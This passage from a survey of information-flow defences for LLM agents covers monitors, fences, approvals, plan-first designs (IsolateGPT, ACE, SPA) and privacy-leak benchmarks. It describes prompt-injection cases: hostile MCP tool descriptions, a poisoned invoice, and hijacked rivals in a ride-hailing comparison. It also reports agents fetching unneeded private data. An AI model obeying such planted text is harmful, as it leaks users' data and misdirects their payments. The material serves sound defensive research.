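The proof works because the real agent differs from the reference agent only in making extra calls. The monitor denies each extra call without changing its own state, so the real agent returns to where it was before the call, while the reference agent waits. Dongol notes that this fence is the trusted-action policy from FIDES, with a single label for the whole context.

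The position of the fence matters. In three of the small cases, the plan itself gives up its sending tool, through a command called a lock:

| Order of steps | What can still get out through the sending tool |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret, before the lock takes effect |
| Read the email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in memory, before the lock takes effect |
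| Lock, read the email, read a secret | Nothing |

With a processor, the instruction that leaks data is already in the program, so a designer can put a barrier just before it. This doesn't work for an agent, because the extra call that leaks data is not in the plan and can come at any time after the agent reads the data. Locking just before the agent reads a secret is therefore too late if its memory already holds something private.

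Giving a tool back can undo the protection. For example, suppose an agent reads a private report every day and regains its sending tool each time. On the second day, its context still contains the first day's email, so the new report can leave. The agent passes if each round begins with a fresh session that empties the context, and only that session restores the tool. Because such an agent never finishes, Dongol proves a separate version of the theorem for endless runs, which adds the condition that the model cannot keep following untrusted text forever.

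The third condition matters because untrusted text may be able to make the model change stored values as well as call a tool. The model could then put a secret into a variable that the plan was already going to send, and revoking other tools would not stop the leak. The fence works again if the software discards such changes, provided that the fence restricts further reads as well as calls.

Fences can also block work the user wants done. Dongol models a reported case of the GitHub attack from the previous section. In that case, the agent published the private data in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. Revoking the pull-request tool once the agent reads an issue prevents the leak. But the user had asked the agent to look at the open issues, and dealing with them might have required a pull request.

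### Approving a tool or an exact message

An approval lets the agent use a tool after reading untrusted content. Suppose the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the plan sends it. The agent's memory also holds private data that the plan never sends.

If Alice's approval covers the tool, it permits the next message, whatever that message says. An extra call between her approval and the planned reply can send out the private data and use up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply Alice wanted to send. A limit of one message per run has the same weakness, unless the plan sends its message before reading anything untrusted.

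If the approval covers the exact text and recipient, only the approved reply can leave. This is secure against an attacker who sees contents and order, whatever extra calls are made to the sending tool, as long as the model does not follow untrusted text forever. It is also more work for Alice, who has to read what she approves.

Timing can still reveal something. Suppose that an extra call tries to send the private data just after Alice approves her reply:

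| | Private data differs from the reply | Private data equals the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Extra call | Denied | Allowed, one step early |
| Planned call | Allowed | Denied, because the approval is spent |
| What the recipient gets | The reply, on time | The reply, one step early |

The recipient gets one message with the same text whether or not the private data matches the reply, but someone who can measure when it arrives learns whether there was a match. The reference agent always sends the reply at the planned step, so the real agent passes if the attacker sees only contents and fails if the attacker also sees timing. For a long document, a match is unlikely and the leak is small. If the private value is a yes or no and the reply is one word, the timing may reveal the value completely.

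### Private data in the quarantined model

Three of the cases apply the comparison to the Dual LLM design. In each, the plan gives the quarantined model both the user's private notes and a stranger's email. The reference agent's quarantined model always answers honestly, so its answer depends only on the email.

Without labels, the agent leaks, because the quarantined model can copy the notes into the reply.

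With labels, the answer counts as private because the notes were among its inputs, so the monitor refuses to send it to the stranger. The agent is then relatively secure whatever the quarantined model does. But the monitor also refuses honest replies, so the stranger receives nothing from either agent and the result amounts to noninterference. The notes may still leak if the stranger can see the contents of a refused message, for example in an error log. Seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

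In the last version, the plan keeps the labels but sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so either message passes the check. A misled model can base its answer on what the notes say, which reveals one bit about them to the stranger. The agent therefore fails whether or not timing is considered. These labels correspond to CaMeL's normal mode. Dongol does not assess CaMeL's strict mode, which labels whatever depends on a private condition, or SPA's check on branches.

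The three properties compare as follows on the main cases:

| Agent | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers meeting requests with the user's availability | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Also holds a reset code, which planted text can add to the reply | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sends 1 or 0 depending on a quarantined model's answer | Fails | Passes | Fails |

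Relative security allows some implicit flows. The earlier plan with two messages about when to talk satisfies it, because the reference agent reveals whether the project is late just as the real agent does. The agent in the last row fails because its choice was meant to depend on the email and depends on the notes only when the model is misled.

### What the proofs take for granted

PlanTERS contains 25 example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and whether the other six are secure depends on what the attacker can see or what the model can do. The definitions and proofs fill about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a language in which a computer checks every step. Dongol produced the theorems and proofs with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and checked the paper's definitions and theorems against the Isabelle versions.

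The proofs are correct, but they concern a small mathematical model of an agent. A real system has the guarantee only if it meets seven assumptions, including that every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor. Most of the ten secure verdicts also cover only the one attack in the example, so general results such as the fence theorem are more useful to a designer. Garby and colleagues narrow the gap between proof and program. Their theorems are checked in Lean, a similar language, and apply to the same interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model.

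**A trusted planner.** The fence theorem holds for every plan, including bad ones. An agent whose plan sends the user's whole mailbox to a stranger still counts as relatively secure, because the reference agent sends it too. In the Project X task, an agent whose planner chose the wrong manager would also count as relatively secure.

Dongol's answer is a disclosure bound, a function δ that picks out the part of the secrets the plan may reveal, such as the calendar. The reference agent stays within the bound if, for every pair of its runs:

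Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and δ(Sec(r₁)) = δ(Sec(r₂)) ⇒ Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂)

If the reference agent meets this condition and the real agent is relatively secure, then the real agent meets it too. This again requires a written release policy, which relative security was supposed to avoid, but checking the policy is much easier because the designer can do it on an agent that ignores planted text.

**Correct labels.** A fence takes effect at the first untrusted read, so the monitor has to recognise that the source is untrusted. Even the user's own calendar is untrusted if outsiders can add invitations to it. Labels can also be lost between sessions. In a case from Cai and colleagues, an agent saves a confidential forecast in one session and puts it into a report days later. The FIDES-style baseline doesn't connect the report to the confidential forecast because its labels ended with the first session.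 A proof that the software combines labels correctly does not help if a label is missing.

The proof assumes there are no side channels, but the attacker may have one, for example if displaying a reply loads an image from an outside server. Dongol also excludes tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs, because the request could contain private data.

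The number of messages alone can reveal private data. Suppose the monitor lets the agent fetch only one newsletter page, and the agent tries to fetch that page if a private value is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. Anyone who can see visits to the newsletter page learns whether the value is 0. The definition based on contents and order can miss this leak, because it compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between consecutive reads. The definition that includes timing catches this leak but can miss others, because it compares only runs with the same number of steps.

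If a monitor denies every call, any agent is relatively secure, because neither it nor the reference agent can do anything. A verdict of relative security therefore needs to be reported with a task completion rate, which shows whether the monitor allows useful work.

Removing a tool can also make an agent fail a check it would otherwise pass. Suppose the plan emails a private report to an outsider, and planted text can make the model send the same report through a web request. The agent passes because the plan already reveals the report. If the monitor revokes only the email tool, the reference agent no longer reveals anything, but the real agent can still send the report through the web request, so it fails. Adding a tool can also create a leak. The agent that summarises Alice's email is secure with either the inbox tool or the fetching tool alone, but it leaks when it has both.

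## Tool descriptions and stored results as inputs to the plan

Installing a tool also adds text to the planner's context, because the planner needs a description of the tool to use it. A plan-first agent writes its plan before it reads any tool output, but after it has read the user's request, the names and descriptions of the available tools, and often material from earlier requests, such as conversation history or saved results. If an attacker wrote any of this text, they can influence the plan, and software that enforces the plan exactly will then carry out the attacker's version.

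### Text that comes with a tool

Most planner designs treat tool descriptions as trusted. This is reasonable when one developer writes every tool, but less so when users connect tools from outside suppliers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024, makes such connections easy. In MCP, an outside program called a server offers one or more tools. When an agent connects, the server sends the tools' names and descriptions, and the agent's software puts them into the model's context.

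Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested attacks hidden in tool descriptions. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each test, they added a tool with hostile instructions in its description and gave the model an ordinary request. The added tool never runs. When the attack works, its description leads the model to misuse a legitimate tool, for example by reading a private file first or changing the recipient of an email. Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable model, o1-mini. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe current ones, but an ordinary planner still has to read tool descriptions.

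Defences that start only when the agent reads its first tool output come too late for this attack. Labels could in principle cover it, since Costa and colleagues' labelled loop takes tool descriptions into account when it labels the model's output. But if the software labelled an outside supplier's description as untrusted, the planner's context would be untrusted from the start. A policy that requires a trusted context for consequential actions would then block all of them, including those the user wanted.

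Under the protocol's specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), software should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This includes annotations that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only and still use it to delete the user's files, so anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox. In practice, most client software treats any server the user has installed as trusted.

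Reviewing a tool before installing it helps only while the tool stays the same. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP doesn't tie an approval to a particular version of a description. A server can pass a review and later send a different description or change what its tools do.

### IsolateGPT and its trusted planner

In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) tried to contain hostile tools by running each tool, which they call an app, in a separate process with its own language model. A central hub contains the planner and uses ordinary code to pass messages between apps. This code asks the user before letting one app send data to another. It also compares each request to send data with the planner's plan and adds a warning if the request is unexpected.

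In a benchmark of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against a version of the system without isolation. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission dialog with a warning. The test didn't measure how many users would have clicked "allow" despite the warning, so it is unknown how many of those attacks would have succeeded.

The dialogs also let a user stop a leak that involved no attacker. In one test, a user told a medical app about recent heart surgery while booking an appointment, then asked a travel app to book a flight. The travel app's description included a request for any personal information already on record. The unprotected system sent the travel app the user's medical history, while IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first and the user refused.

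A warning is reliable only if the plan it is based on is reliable. The hub's planner reads the request, the earlier conversation and the description of every installed app. Wu and colleagues assume that someone has vetted both the descriptions and the stored data.

*ACE*, a paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, showed what happens when that assumption fails. In its example, a user wanted to compare fares from two ride-hailing apps, one of them hostile. The hostile app's description made the planner leave out the other app, so the user saw only one fare and didn't know the other was missing.

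Two further attacks used the hostile app's output, which IsolateGPT passes to a model that manages the run. One made this model stop before calling the rival app, and the other made it report a false fare for that app. Wu and colleagues had tested similar interference between two ride-hailing apps and found that isolation prevented it. Isolation kept the apps apart, but the managing model still read both apps' output.

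### Planning before looking at the tools

ACE keeps installed apps' descriptions away from the planner altogether. It handles a request in five steps:

1. A model reads the request and invents the apps that it would need. Each of these abstract apps has a name, a description, and types for its inputs and outputs, but no code.
2. The model writes a plan that uses the abstract apps, as a program in a restricted form of Python.
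3. A separate stage matches each abstract app to an installed one.
4. Software checks whether the resulting plan could send private data to an app that isn't cleared to receive it.
5. If the plan passes, software runs it without changing its structure.

For a request to load a file and summarise it, the plan might look like this, in simplified form:

```
doc = DocumentLoader("file.txt")
summary = TextSummarizer(doc)
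display(summary)
```

Neither app in this plan exists yet. The planner generated both names from the request, so no supplier could influence them. A developer can also give the planner a general description of its environment, as long as none of it comes from the apps' own descriptions.

A model does read the installed apps' descriptions in the third step, but with much less power over the plan. Software first shortlists apps whose descriptions resemble that of the abstract app. The model then checks separately whether each pair of abstract and installed apps fits. It never compares two rivals, so one app's description cannot make it ignore the other. A description can still make its own app look suitable, however. An earlier version of the paper, *ACE* (2025), prefers one plan over another only when the privileges its apps need, such as access to files or the network, are a strict subset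 of the other's.

The fourth step is an information-flow check like those in earlier sections, except that it finishes before any app runs. The user labels the request, and each app has a clearance. If a plan passes bank details labeled "financial" to an email app cleared only for "personal" data, the check rejects the plan.

In another of the paper's examples, a loop sends out the contents of a variable and then loads bank details into the same variable. The first pass sends nothing private, but the second sends the bank details. ACE finds this leak by repeating its analysis of the loop until the labels stop changing. The check can't protect data that the user forgot to label.

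In the last step, each app runs in its own container, and software checks that the app's output has the declared type. When the hostile ride-hailing app returned instructions instead of a price, ACE showed an error for that app and the correct fare for the competing app. The check would not have caught a false price of the correct type.

### What the tests of ACE covered

On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks, ACE never called the attacker's app, whichever model it used. On Agent Security Bench, it called the attacker's app in 3 of 2,000 trials. In all three, the matching model chose the app because its description suited the request, and the injected instruction had no effect. Li and colleagues therefore don't count these as security violations. Still, a supplier who wanted to receive a user's data could get an app chosen by describing it attractively.

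The attacks in both benchmarks are in tool output, which any fixed plan keeps away from the planner. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about abstract planning, which is meant to protect the planner from tool descriptions. The evidence that it does so comes mainly from the ride-hailing case, in which ACE showed both fares despite the hostile description.

ACE called the right app in 60% to 85% of the InjecAgent cases, depending on the model, but that benchmark doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. On a benchmark that does, from the agent software company LangChain, ACE got 80% to 100% of the tasks right with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

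Li and colleagues cannot formally guarantee that their check finds every leak because Python is too complicated, and they suggest a purpose-built planning language as future work. ACE also handles each request separately, so it cannot use information from earlier ones.

### An invoice read on Monday and paid on Tuesday

SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, has its own planning language and keeps results between requests. In their main example of why storage is risky, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. An attacker has planted a false bank account number and a hidden instruction in the invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday".

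The invoice stored on Monday can cause harm on Tuesday in two ways. If the agent gives its planner the stored text, the hidden instruction can influence Tuesday's plan. Even if the planner never receives the text, the false account number can still redirect the payment. Fixing each day's plan in advance does not prevent either, because Monday's tool output is available before Tuesday's planning begins.

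SPA calls its planner only once per request, so the planner must write the whole plan at the start, as a list of steps of six types:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| Retrieve | Loads a stored result from an earlier request |
| Tool | Calls a tool; no other step can have an effect outside the agent |
| Quarantined model | Turns text into structured data |
| Display | Shows something to the user |
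| Condition | Makes a comparison and runs one of two lists of steps |
| Loop | Runs a list of steps once for each item in a collection |

For the Acme invoice, the two plans could be:

```
Monday
1   tool: read the Acme invoice → invoice
2   quarantined model: extract account and amount from invoice → details
3   display: details

Tuesday
1   retrieve: details
2   tool: send_money(details.account, details.amount)
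```

The language is deliberately limited. An argument can be a fixed value, a variable, part of a variable, or a list or object built from these, but not a calculation. A condition can make only one simple comparison, such as checking whether two values are equal, so a planner that needs "and" or "or" has to nest conditions. These limits let software determine which data each step depends on without running the plan.

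### Checking the whole plan first

Before anything runs, SPA goes through the plan in order and works out a confidentiality and an integrity label for every value. A tool's policy states the most restrictive label it accepts. Let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels of the values that a tool step uses, and let pc be the program-counter label, which covers the conditions that led to the step. In the notation used for FIDES, the step passes if:

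pc ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊑ the tool's limit

A single unsuitable argument therefore makes its step fail and causes the whole plan to be rejected. As in FIDES, results inherit the labels of whatever produced them, so a quarantined model's summary of an untrusted invoice is still untrusted.

Inside a branch, SPA adds the label of the condition to pc, which covers implicit flows. It checks both branches because either could run. Inside a loop, it adds the label of the collection being iterated over. For example, a user might specify an account and an amount but ask the agent to pay only if the invoice is overdue. The account and amount are trusted, but the decision to pay depends on an untrusted invoice. If the payment tool accepts only trusted input, SPA rejects the plan.

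SPA is less strict with display steps. If the policy forbids showing an item, SPA replaces it with a marker and shows the rest of the answer. Girrens and Wang chose this because showing text to the user has no outside effect of its own, although data can also leak through an answer.

SPA checks a plan before running it, while FIDES checks each call as the agent reaches it. FIDES may therefore complete several actions before it blocks one. SPA never leaves a job half done because of a label violation, but it may reject a plan because of a branch that would not have run.

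### What the next planner sees

After a request, SPA stores each result from a tool or quarantined model in three parts:

- **The value**, such as the account number and amount. Planners never see it.
- **The label**, which returns with the value when a later plan retrieves it.
- **A description**, which later planners can read. It gives the format of the result, why the earlier planner wanted it, what it represents, and which request produced it.

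On Tuesday, the planner can see that Monday's request produced payment details for an Acme invoice, which is enough to write the plan above. It can't see the account number or the hidden instruction. When SPA checks the plan, the retrieve step brings back Monday's label, which marks the details as untrusted. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan and no money is sent.

SPA would reject the same plan even if the invoice were genuine. SPA has no form of endorsement, so the user can't confirm the account number and let the payment go ahead. Girrens and Wang suggest adding a limited form of endorsement and separate rules for individual arguments.

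The earlier planner wrote the explanatory parts of the description before it saw the result, so the invoice cannot have influenced them. But a tool's description might have, because in SPA's ordinary mode, called concrete planning, the planner reads the descriptions of the installed tools. A hostile description could influence both the plan and the notes the planner leaves for later planners. SPA therefore offers abstract planning as an option, using the same idea as ACE.

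| Design | Installed tools' descriptions | Content from earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | The planner reads them | The planner reads the earlier conversation |
| ACE | Only the matching stage reads them | None; each request starts afresh |
| SPA, concrete planning | The planner reads them | The planner reads earlier requests and descriptions of stored results |
| SPA, abstract planning | Only the matching stage reads them | The planner reads earlier requests and descriptions of stored results |

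### How much the fixed plan did by itself

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano as both planner and quarantined model. Each configuration had 97 runs without an attack and 949 with one. AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so they also built a version called AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests. In one example, the user asks about a networking event in the calendar, then asks for the invitees' email addresses. The attacker's text is present from the start, and the benchmark scores the result after the last request.

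| Configuration | Single requests: tasks completed | Single requests: attacks succeeding | Several requests: tasks completed | Several requests: attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete planning, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Concrete planning, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Abstract planning, no label checks | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Abstract planning, label checks | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
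| Concrete planning, no label checks, stored values visible to the planner | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. With a fixed plan but no label checks (first row), only 4 of the 949 attacks on single requests succeeded. All four were on the same banking task, where a quarantined model read hostile text and its output went into a sensitive tool call. Three caused unauthorised payments and one changed the user's password. Label checks stopped all four but cut task completion by 24 percentage points. About 53% of runs ended at the check, usually because the plan passed tool output to a tool that required trusted input.

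The fixed plan therefore left little for the label checks to stop. The number of attacks the plan itself prevented is less clear, because Girrens and Wang didn't test the same model in an ordinary agent. Some of the 945 failed attacks might have failed against that agent too.

With label checks, the attack success rate over several requests was 0.2%, or about two runs. Girrens and Wang describe two travel runs that the benchmark scored as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan. These may be scoring errors rather than real failures of the checks.

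### Why abstract planning mostly failed

About three quarters of the runs with abstract planning stopped because SPA couldn't match the invented tools to installed ones. The planner has to guess which tools exist from the request alone, and an installed tool may divide the work differently or return less information than the invented one. For each invented tool, SPA considers at most three installed tools with similar enough descriptions. A model then has to write code that converts inputs and outputs between the two tools' formats. If one tool in the plan has no match, SPA abandons the whole request.

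A plan with several tools is therefore much more likely to fail than a plan with one. If each match succeeded 85% of the time and the matches were independent, all three matches in a three-tool plan would succeed only 61% of the time. This may partly explain why ACE did so much better on InjecAgent, where using one expected app counts as success. The two systems also used different models.

The zero attack success rates for abstract planning are weak evidence of its security, because only about one run in ten got as far as calling a tool. The completion rates, though low, still somewhat overstate its performance. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, abstract planning scored 31%, all from five tasks that the benchmark counts as complete when the agent does nothing.

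### Whether hidden results are still useful

The planner could still use stored values that were hidden from it. With concrete planning and no label checks, later plans retrieved an earlier result in 95.4% of the cases where the benchmark expected it and the result was in the store. The rate drops to 80.1% if cases where the earlier request failed to store anything count as failures. With label checks, the two rates were 89.9% and 73.4%. With abstract planning, the second rate was below 15% because most earlier requests had stored nothing.

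When the planner could also read the stored values (last row of the table), completion rose by only 3.4 percentage points overall. It rose from 56% to 81% on banking tasks but fell from 70% to 50% on travel tasks. However, there were only 20 travel tasks, and two of the failures were badly formatted plans.

Attack success doubled from 0.3% to 0.6%, which is still very low for a planner that can read whatever an attacker has put into the store. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used "only weakly exercises delayed memory poisoning", so they don't conclude that such a planner is safe. The attack was written to hijack an agent during the current task, and few of its instructions would make sense to a planner that read them one request later. The false account number in the Acme invoice is a delayed attack that contains no instruction at all, and Girrens and Wang leave tests of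 that kind to future work.

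## Where sensitive data leaves during planning and tool use

When language models only answered questions, a filter on the answer could catch most private data, but an agent can also leak data through database queries, tool arguments, messages to other agents and notes to its own memory. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) survey these channels in *Agents That Know Too Much* and find no benchmark that tests an agent across all of them under one privacy policy. Published leak rates therefore come from separate tests, each with its own definition of a leak, so a higher rate in one test does not mean that the channel involved is more dangerous.

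### Exposure and leakage

An agent that books a medical appointment has to read some medical data, so private data in its context is not a breach in itself. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal exposure, when private data enters the agent's working context, from external leakage, when someone with no right to the data can recover it from something they can observe.

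For each attempt to extract data, U is the set of private items that the agent selected for its own use, and V is the set of items that the attacker could recover from what the agent showed. The agent leaks something if V is not empty, and it leaks everything it selected if U ⊆ V.

The attacker in these tests is the user, such as a customer using a company's assistant, so the usual assumption that the user is trusted does not apply. The tests covered five models on two agents with a memory of earlier records, one agent that retrieves documents, and one that calls tools. The ranges cover the five models.

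| Private data and where the attacker sees it | Attempts that leaked something | Attempts that leaked everything |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory, in the agent's answers or actions | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents, in the answer | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Data in the arguments of a tool call | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results that the agent repeats | 37–100% | 36–100% |

Memory leaked completely with every model. Retrieved documents usually leaked in part. GPT-4o leaked at least one item in 80% of attempts but never every item. Retrieving four documents instead of two increased exposure, but MiniMax-M2.5's share of complete leaks fell from 21% to 6%, perhaps because four documents are harder to reproduce in full.

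These rates are for requests designed to draw out private data. With ordinary requests, the two tool channels leaked in at most 7% of attempts. The document and tool agents each had access to only five private items. The rates are therefore better evidence of how the channels differ than of how often real products leak.

Counting only exact matches understates leakage. Huang and colleagues read 200 outputs and found that 100 revealed private information, 12 of them only in paraphrase.

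### Data the task did not need

The simplest way to limit exposure is to fetch less. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents fetch private data that a task does not require. Its benchmark has 1,182 cases in 16 domains, such as healthcare, finance and law, and involves no attacker. For each case, the researchers decided beforehand which data the agent needed, counting an item as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. Every task could be completed by fetching only the necessary data.

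The cases cover seven kinds of over-acquisition:

| What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|
| Opens an unrelated file with an ordinary name | Reads a staff roster while checking a patient's glucose |
| Opens an unrelated file whose name suggests secrets | Reads a file of passwords during a similar check |
| Opens a second version of the requested file | Reads the spreadsheet behind a loan report, which reveals an offshore fund |
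| Fetches records from the wrong period | Loads a patient's full history when asked for today's readings |
| Requests every field of a record | Gets an identity number and home address along with two laboratory results |
| Opens a file marked confidential | Reads a judge's notes while reviewing a case file |
| Fetches evidence for a sensitive inference | Reads a customer's purchases, which suggest pregnancy, when asked for loyalty points |

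All ten agents over-acquired in some cases, from 6.8% for the small model Llama-3.2-3B to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rate was 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 27.8% for GPT-4.1 and 20.6% for GPT-5.1. None of these is a leading model any longer.

Agents that completed more tasks generally fetched more unneeded data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This is probably partly because agents that struggle with their tools fetch little data of any kind. But the extra data does not seem necessary for completing tasks, since GPT-5.1 completed 85.7% of them, almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4 with 86.5%, and fetched unneeded data less than half as often.

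Zhang and colleagues then added a system prompt that named protected categories, such as health and financial records, and instructed the agent never to expose them without authorisation. Over-acquisition fell from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the five agents tested, the relative reduction ranged from 24% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues call this a small fraction, which understates the larger reductions, but more than half of the over-acquisition remained in every agent. The prompt also instructed agents to refuse certain requests, so refusals may explain some of the improvement.

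Confidentiality warnings written into the data had no reliable effect. In 44 cases with such a warning, five agents were more likely to disclose the protected fact afterwards than in the other cases, and three were less likely. With so few cases, these differences are only a rough guide. Labels like those in FIDES do not rely on the model to heed a warning, but they only restrict what an agent does with data after fetching it. To prevent the fetch, a designer needs tools that return only the requested fields, or a database view limited to the task.

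Data that an agent has read but not sent is exposed but not yet leaked, and PrivacyPeek also tests whether it leaks later. After each task, the researchers switched off the agent's tools and asked a question about the sensitive item. In 29% of all cases, Claude Sonnet 4 had fetched unneeded data and left it out of its answer, but disclosed the sensitive fact when asked. It fetched such data and disclosed nothing at either point in only 4.5% of cases. GPT-5.1 disclosed less often, but of the cases in which it had fetched unneeded data, it disclosed nothing at either point in only 18.5%.

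Whether the later answer is a leak depends on who asks. It is not a leak if a doctor entitled to the whole record asks, but in a shared conversation, or one hijacked by planted text, the answer could reach someone else. The follow-up question is a stress test, and Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how often anyone would ask it in practice. Agents also disclosed the sensitive fact in an average of 13% of cases in which the researchers had detected no unneeded fetch, so the total disclosure rate does not measure the effect of over-acquisition.

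### The company that runs the planner

If the planner's model runs on another company's servers, every query sends the planner's context to that company. In most planner designs, the model is trusted, so this does not count as a leak. Hiding results in variables reduces what the planner reads, but the company still receives the data if the quarantined model runs on the same servers.

PlanTwin, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, designed for this problem, gives the remote planner a simplified model of the user's files and keeps the files themselves on the user's machine. It assumes that the planner does its job but may try to learn what it can from everything it receives. Local software prepares the simplified model in four stages:

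1. It classifies each item, for example as a code file, a document or a store of secrets, and notes what the planner could use it for.
2. It removes names, addresses, file paths, passwords and similar details.
3. It replaces exact values with broad categories, such as "medium" for a file's size or "recent" for its date.
4. It puts the result into a fixed format with no room for free text.

Suppose a developer asks for a security review that compares a program's authentication and payment modules. The planner receives a description of two anonymous code files with those roles, a store of secrets and the links between them, but not the code, file names, keys or developers' names.

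The planner can request only eight kinds of operation, such as auditing an object or comparing two. A local gatekeeper checks each request, runs it on the real files and removes private details from the result. After a comparison, for instance, the planner receives only information about which fields differ, not what they contain.

Several harmless details can together identify a file, so the gatekeeper also keeps a running total for each object *o*. If Δₜ(o) is the cost of the new details disclosed at turn t, the total must stay within a limit τ(o):

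B(o) = Δ₁(o) + Δ₂(o) + … + Δₜ(o) ≤ τ(o)

Disclosing an object's type adds 0.5 to the total, its role 2, its sensitivity 1, each tag describing its contents 1, and each link to another object 3. A file's type, role, sensitivity and two content tags therefore add up to 5.5. One link would bring the total to 8.5, so with a limit of 8 the gatekeeper would withhold the link.

Yu and colleagues compared PlanTwin with two alternatives on 60 synthetic tasks. One sends the planner everything, and the other first removes recognisable personal data by pattern matching. They scored each approach from 0 to 1 on how well the operations in the approved plan matched the expected ones.

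| Planner | Everything sent | Recognisable personal data removed | PlanTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.808 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.689 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.792 |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.810 |

PlanTwin lowered plan quality scores by between 0.01 and 0.04 points with three planners and by 0.14 with Gemini. The scores do not measure how many fewer tasks users would get done, because a plan with the right operations can still fail. Keeping everything local reduced plan quality far more. The best planner small enough to run on the user's own machine scored about 0.57.

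None of the sensitive items planted in the files reached PlanTwin's planner. Pattern matching let 16.5% of them through overall and 88% on coding tasks, where many secrets do not look like ordinary personal data.

PlanTwin hides a file's contents better than its identity. In one test, an observer who saw every field of one object's simplified description picked the right file from 15 candidates 94% of the time, compared with about 7% by guessing. This would matter if, for example, the company running the planner could compare the descriptions with public code. The test did not apply the disclosure limits, which should make matching harder. But strict limits also reduce plan quality, which fell to 0.51 at a quarter of the default limits.

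### What tool requests give away

Even when the whole model runs locally, an agent sends data out whenever it calls an outside service. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026), a talk at the USENIX privacy engineering conference PEPR, gives the example of a user who asks a local agent about the weather at their doctor's office. The agent sends the office's exact coordinates to a weather service, and that request alone can reveal the user's medical visits to the service.

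In preliminary tests of a prototype smart home agent, the request alone revealed personal or sensitive details in most tool calls, though the researchers give no figures. A security policy that exempts lookup tools would miss this kind of leak. The researchers' remedy is a program on a small home computer that makes outgoing requests less specific. For a weather forecast, a town name would usually work as well as exact coordinates.

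Agents also send too much when they pass one tool's output to another. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this data over-exposure. In their example, a user asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The agent reads the transaction record and sends the auditor the card number and security code as well. Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data as what the agent retrieved and sent although the user did not intend to share it and the task did not require it:

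over-exposed = (sent \ (needed ∪ intended)) ∩ retrieved

The AgentRaft system automatically looks for cases where an agent sends out more data than its task requires. It first maps which tools can pass data to which others, and lists the chains that lead from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data out. It then gives the agent ordinary requests that should make it use each chain, and records what the agent sends. Several language models vote on whether each field was necessary for the task. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 97.5% of the fields the vote flagged were unnecessary, and the vote found 98.3% of all the unnecessary fields.

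Lin and colleagues drew on a collection of 6,675 real tools, but the map they tested has 107 tool functions in four settings, such as office work and software development. Their three main results count different things:

| What they counted | Over-exposed |
|---|---|
| Chains of tools, each tested with about five requests | 347 of 608 (57%) |
| Individual requests | 1,158 of 3,035 (38%) |
| Data fields sent during those 1,158 requests | 1,803 of 2,756 (65%) |

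The figure for requests is the best guide to how often the problem occurred, because the figure for chains counts a chain if even one of its requests goes wrong, and the figure for fields leaves out every request that went well. Even the lowest figure is high for agents that nobody was attacking. Lin and colleagues blame both tools that return whole records and models that pass them on, and they recommend splitting broad tools into narrower ones.

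*Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, February 2024) tested what happens when an attacker does take part. Its current version, from 2025 or later, covers 14 attack strategies, 20 tool scenarios and ten agents, which use six openly available models from 2024. Each agent could access email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage, and was told never to reveal a secret stored there.

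Every agent revealed the secret in some trials. A plain request worked 1% to 7% of the time against most models and 39% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B. The attack strategies raised these rates by a factor of 1.3 to 8. Defences such as marking untrusted text or screening it with a classifier cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, but 24% of attacks still succeeded against the most vulnerable agent.

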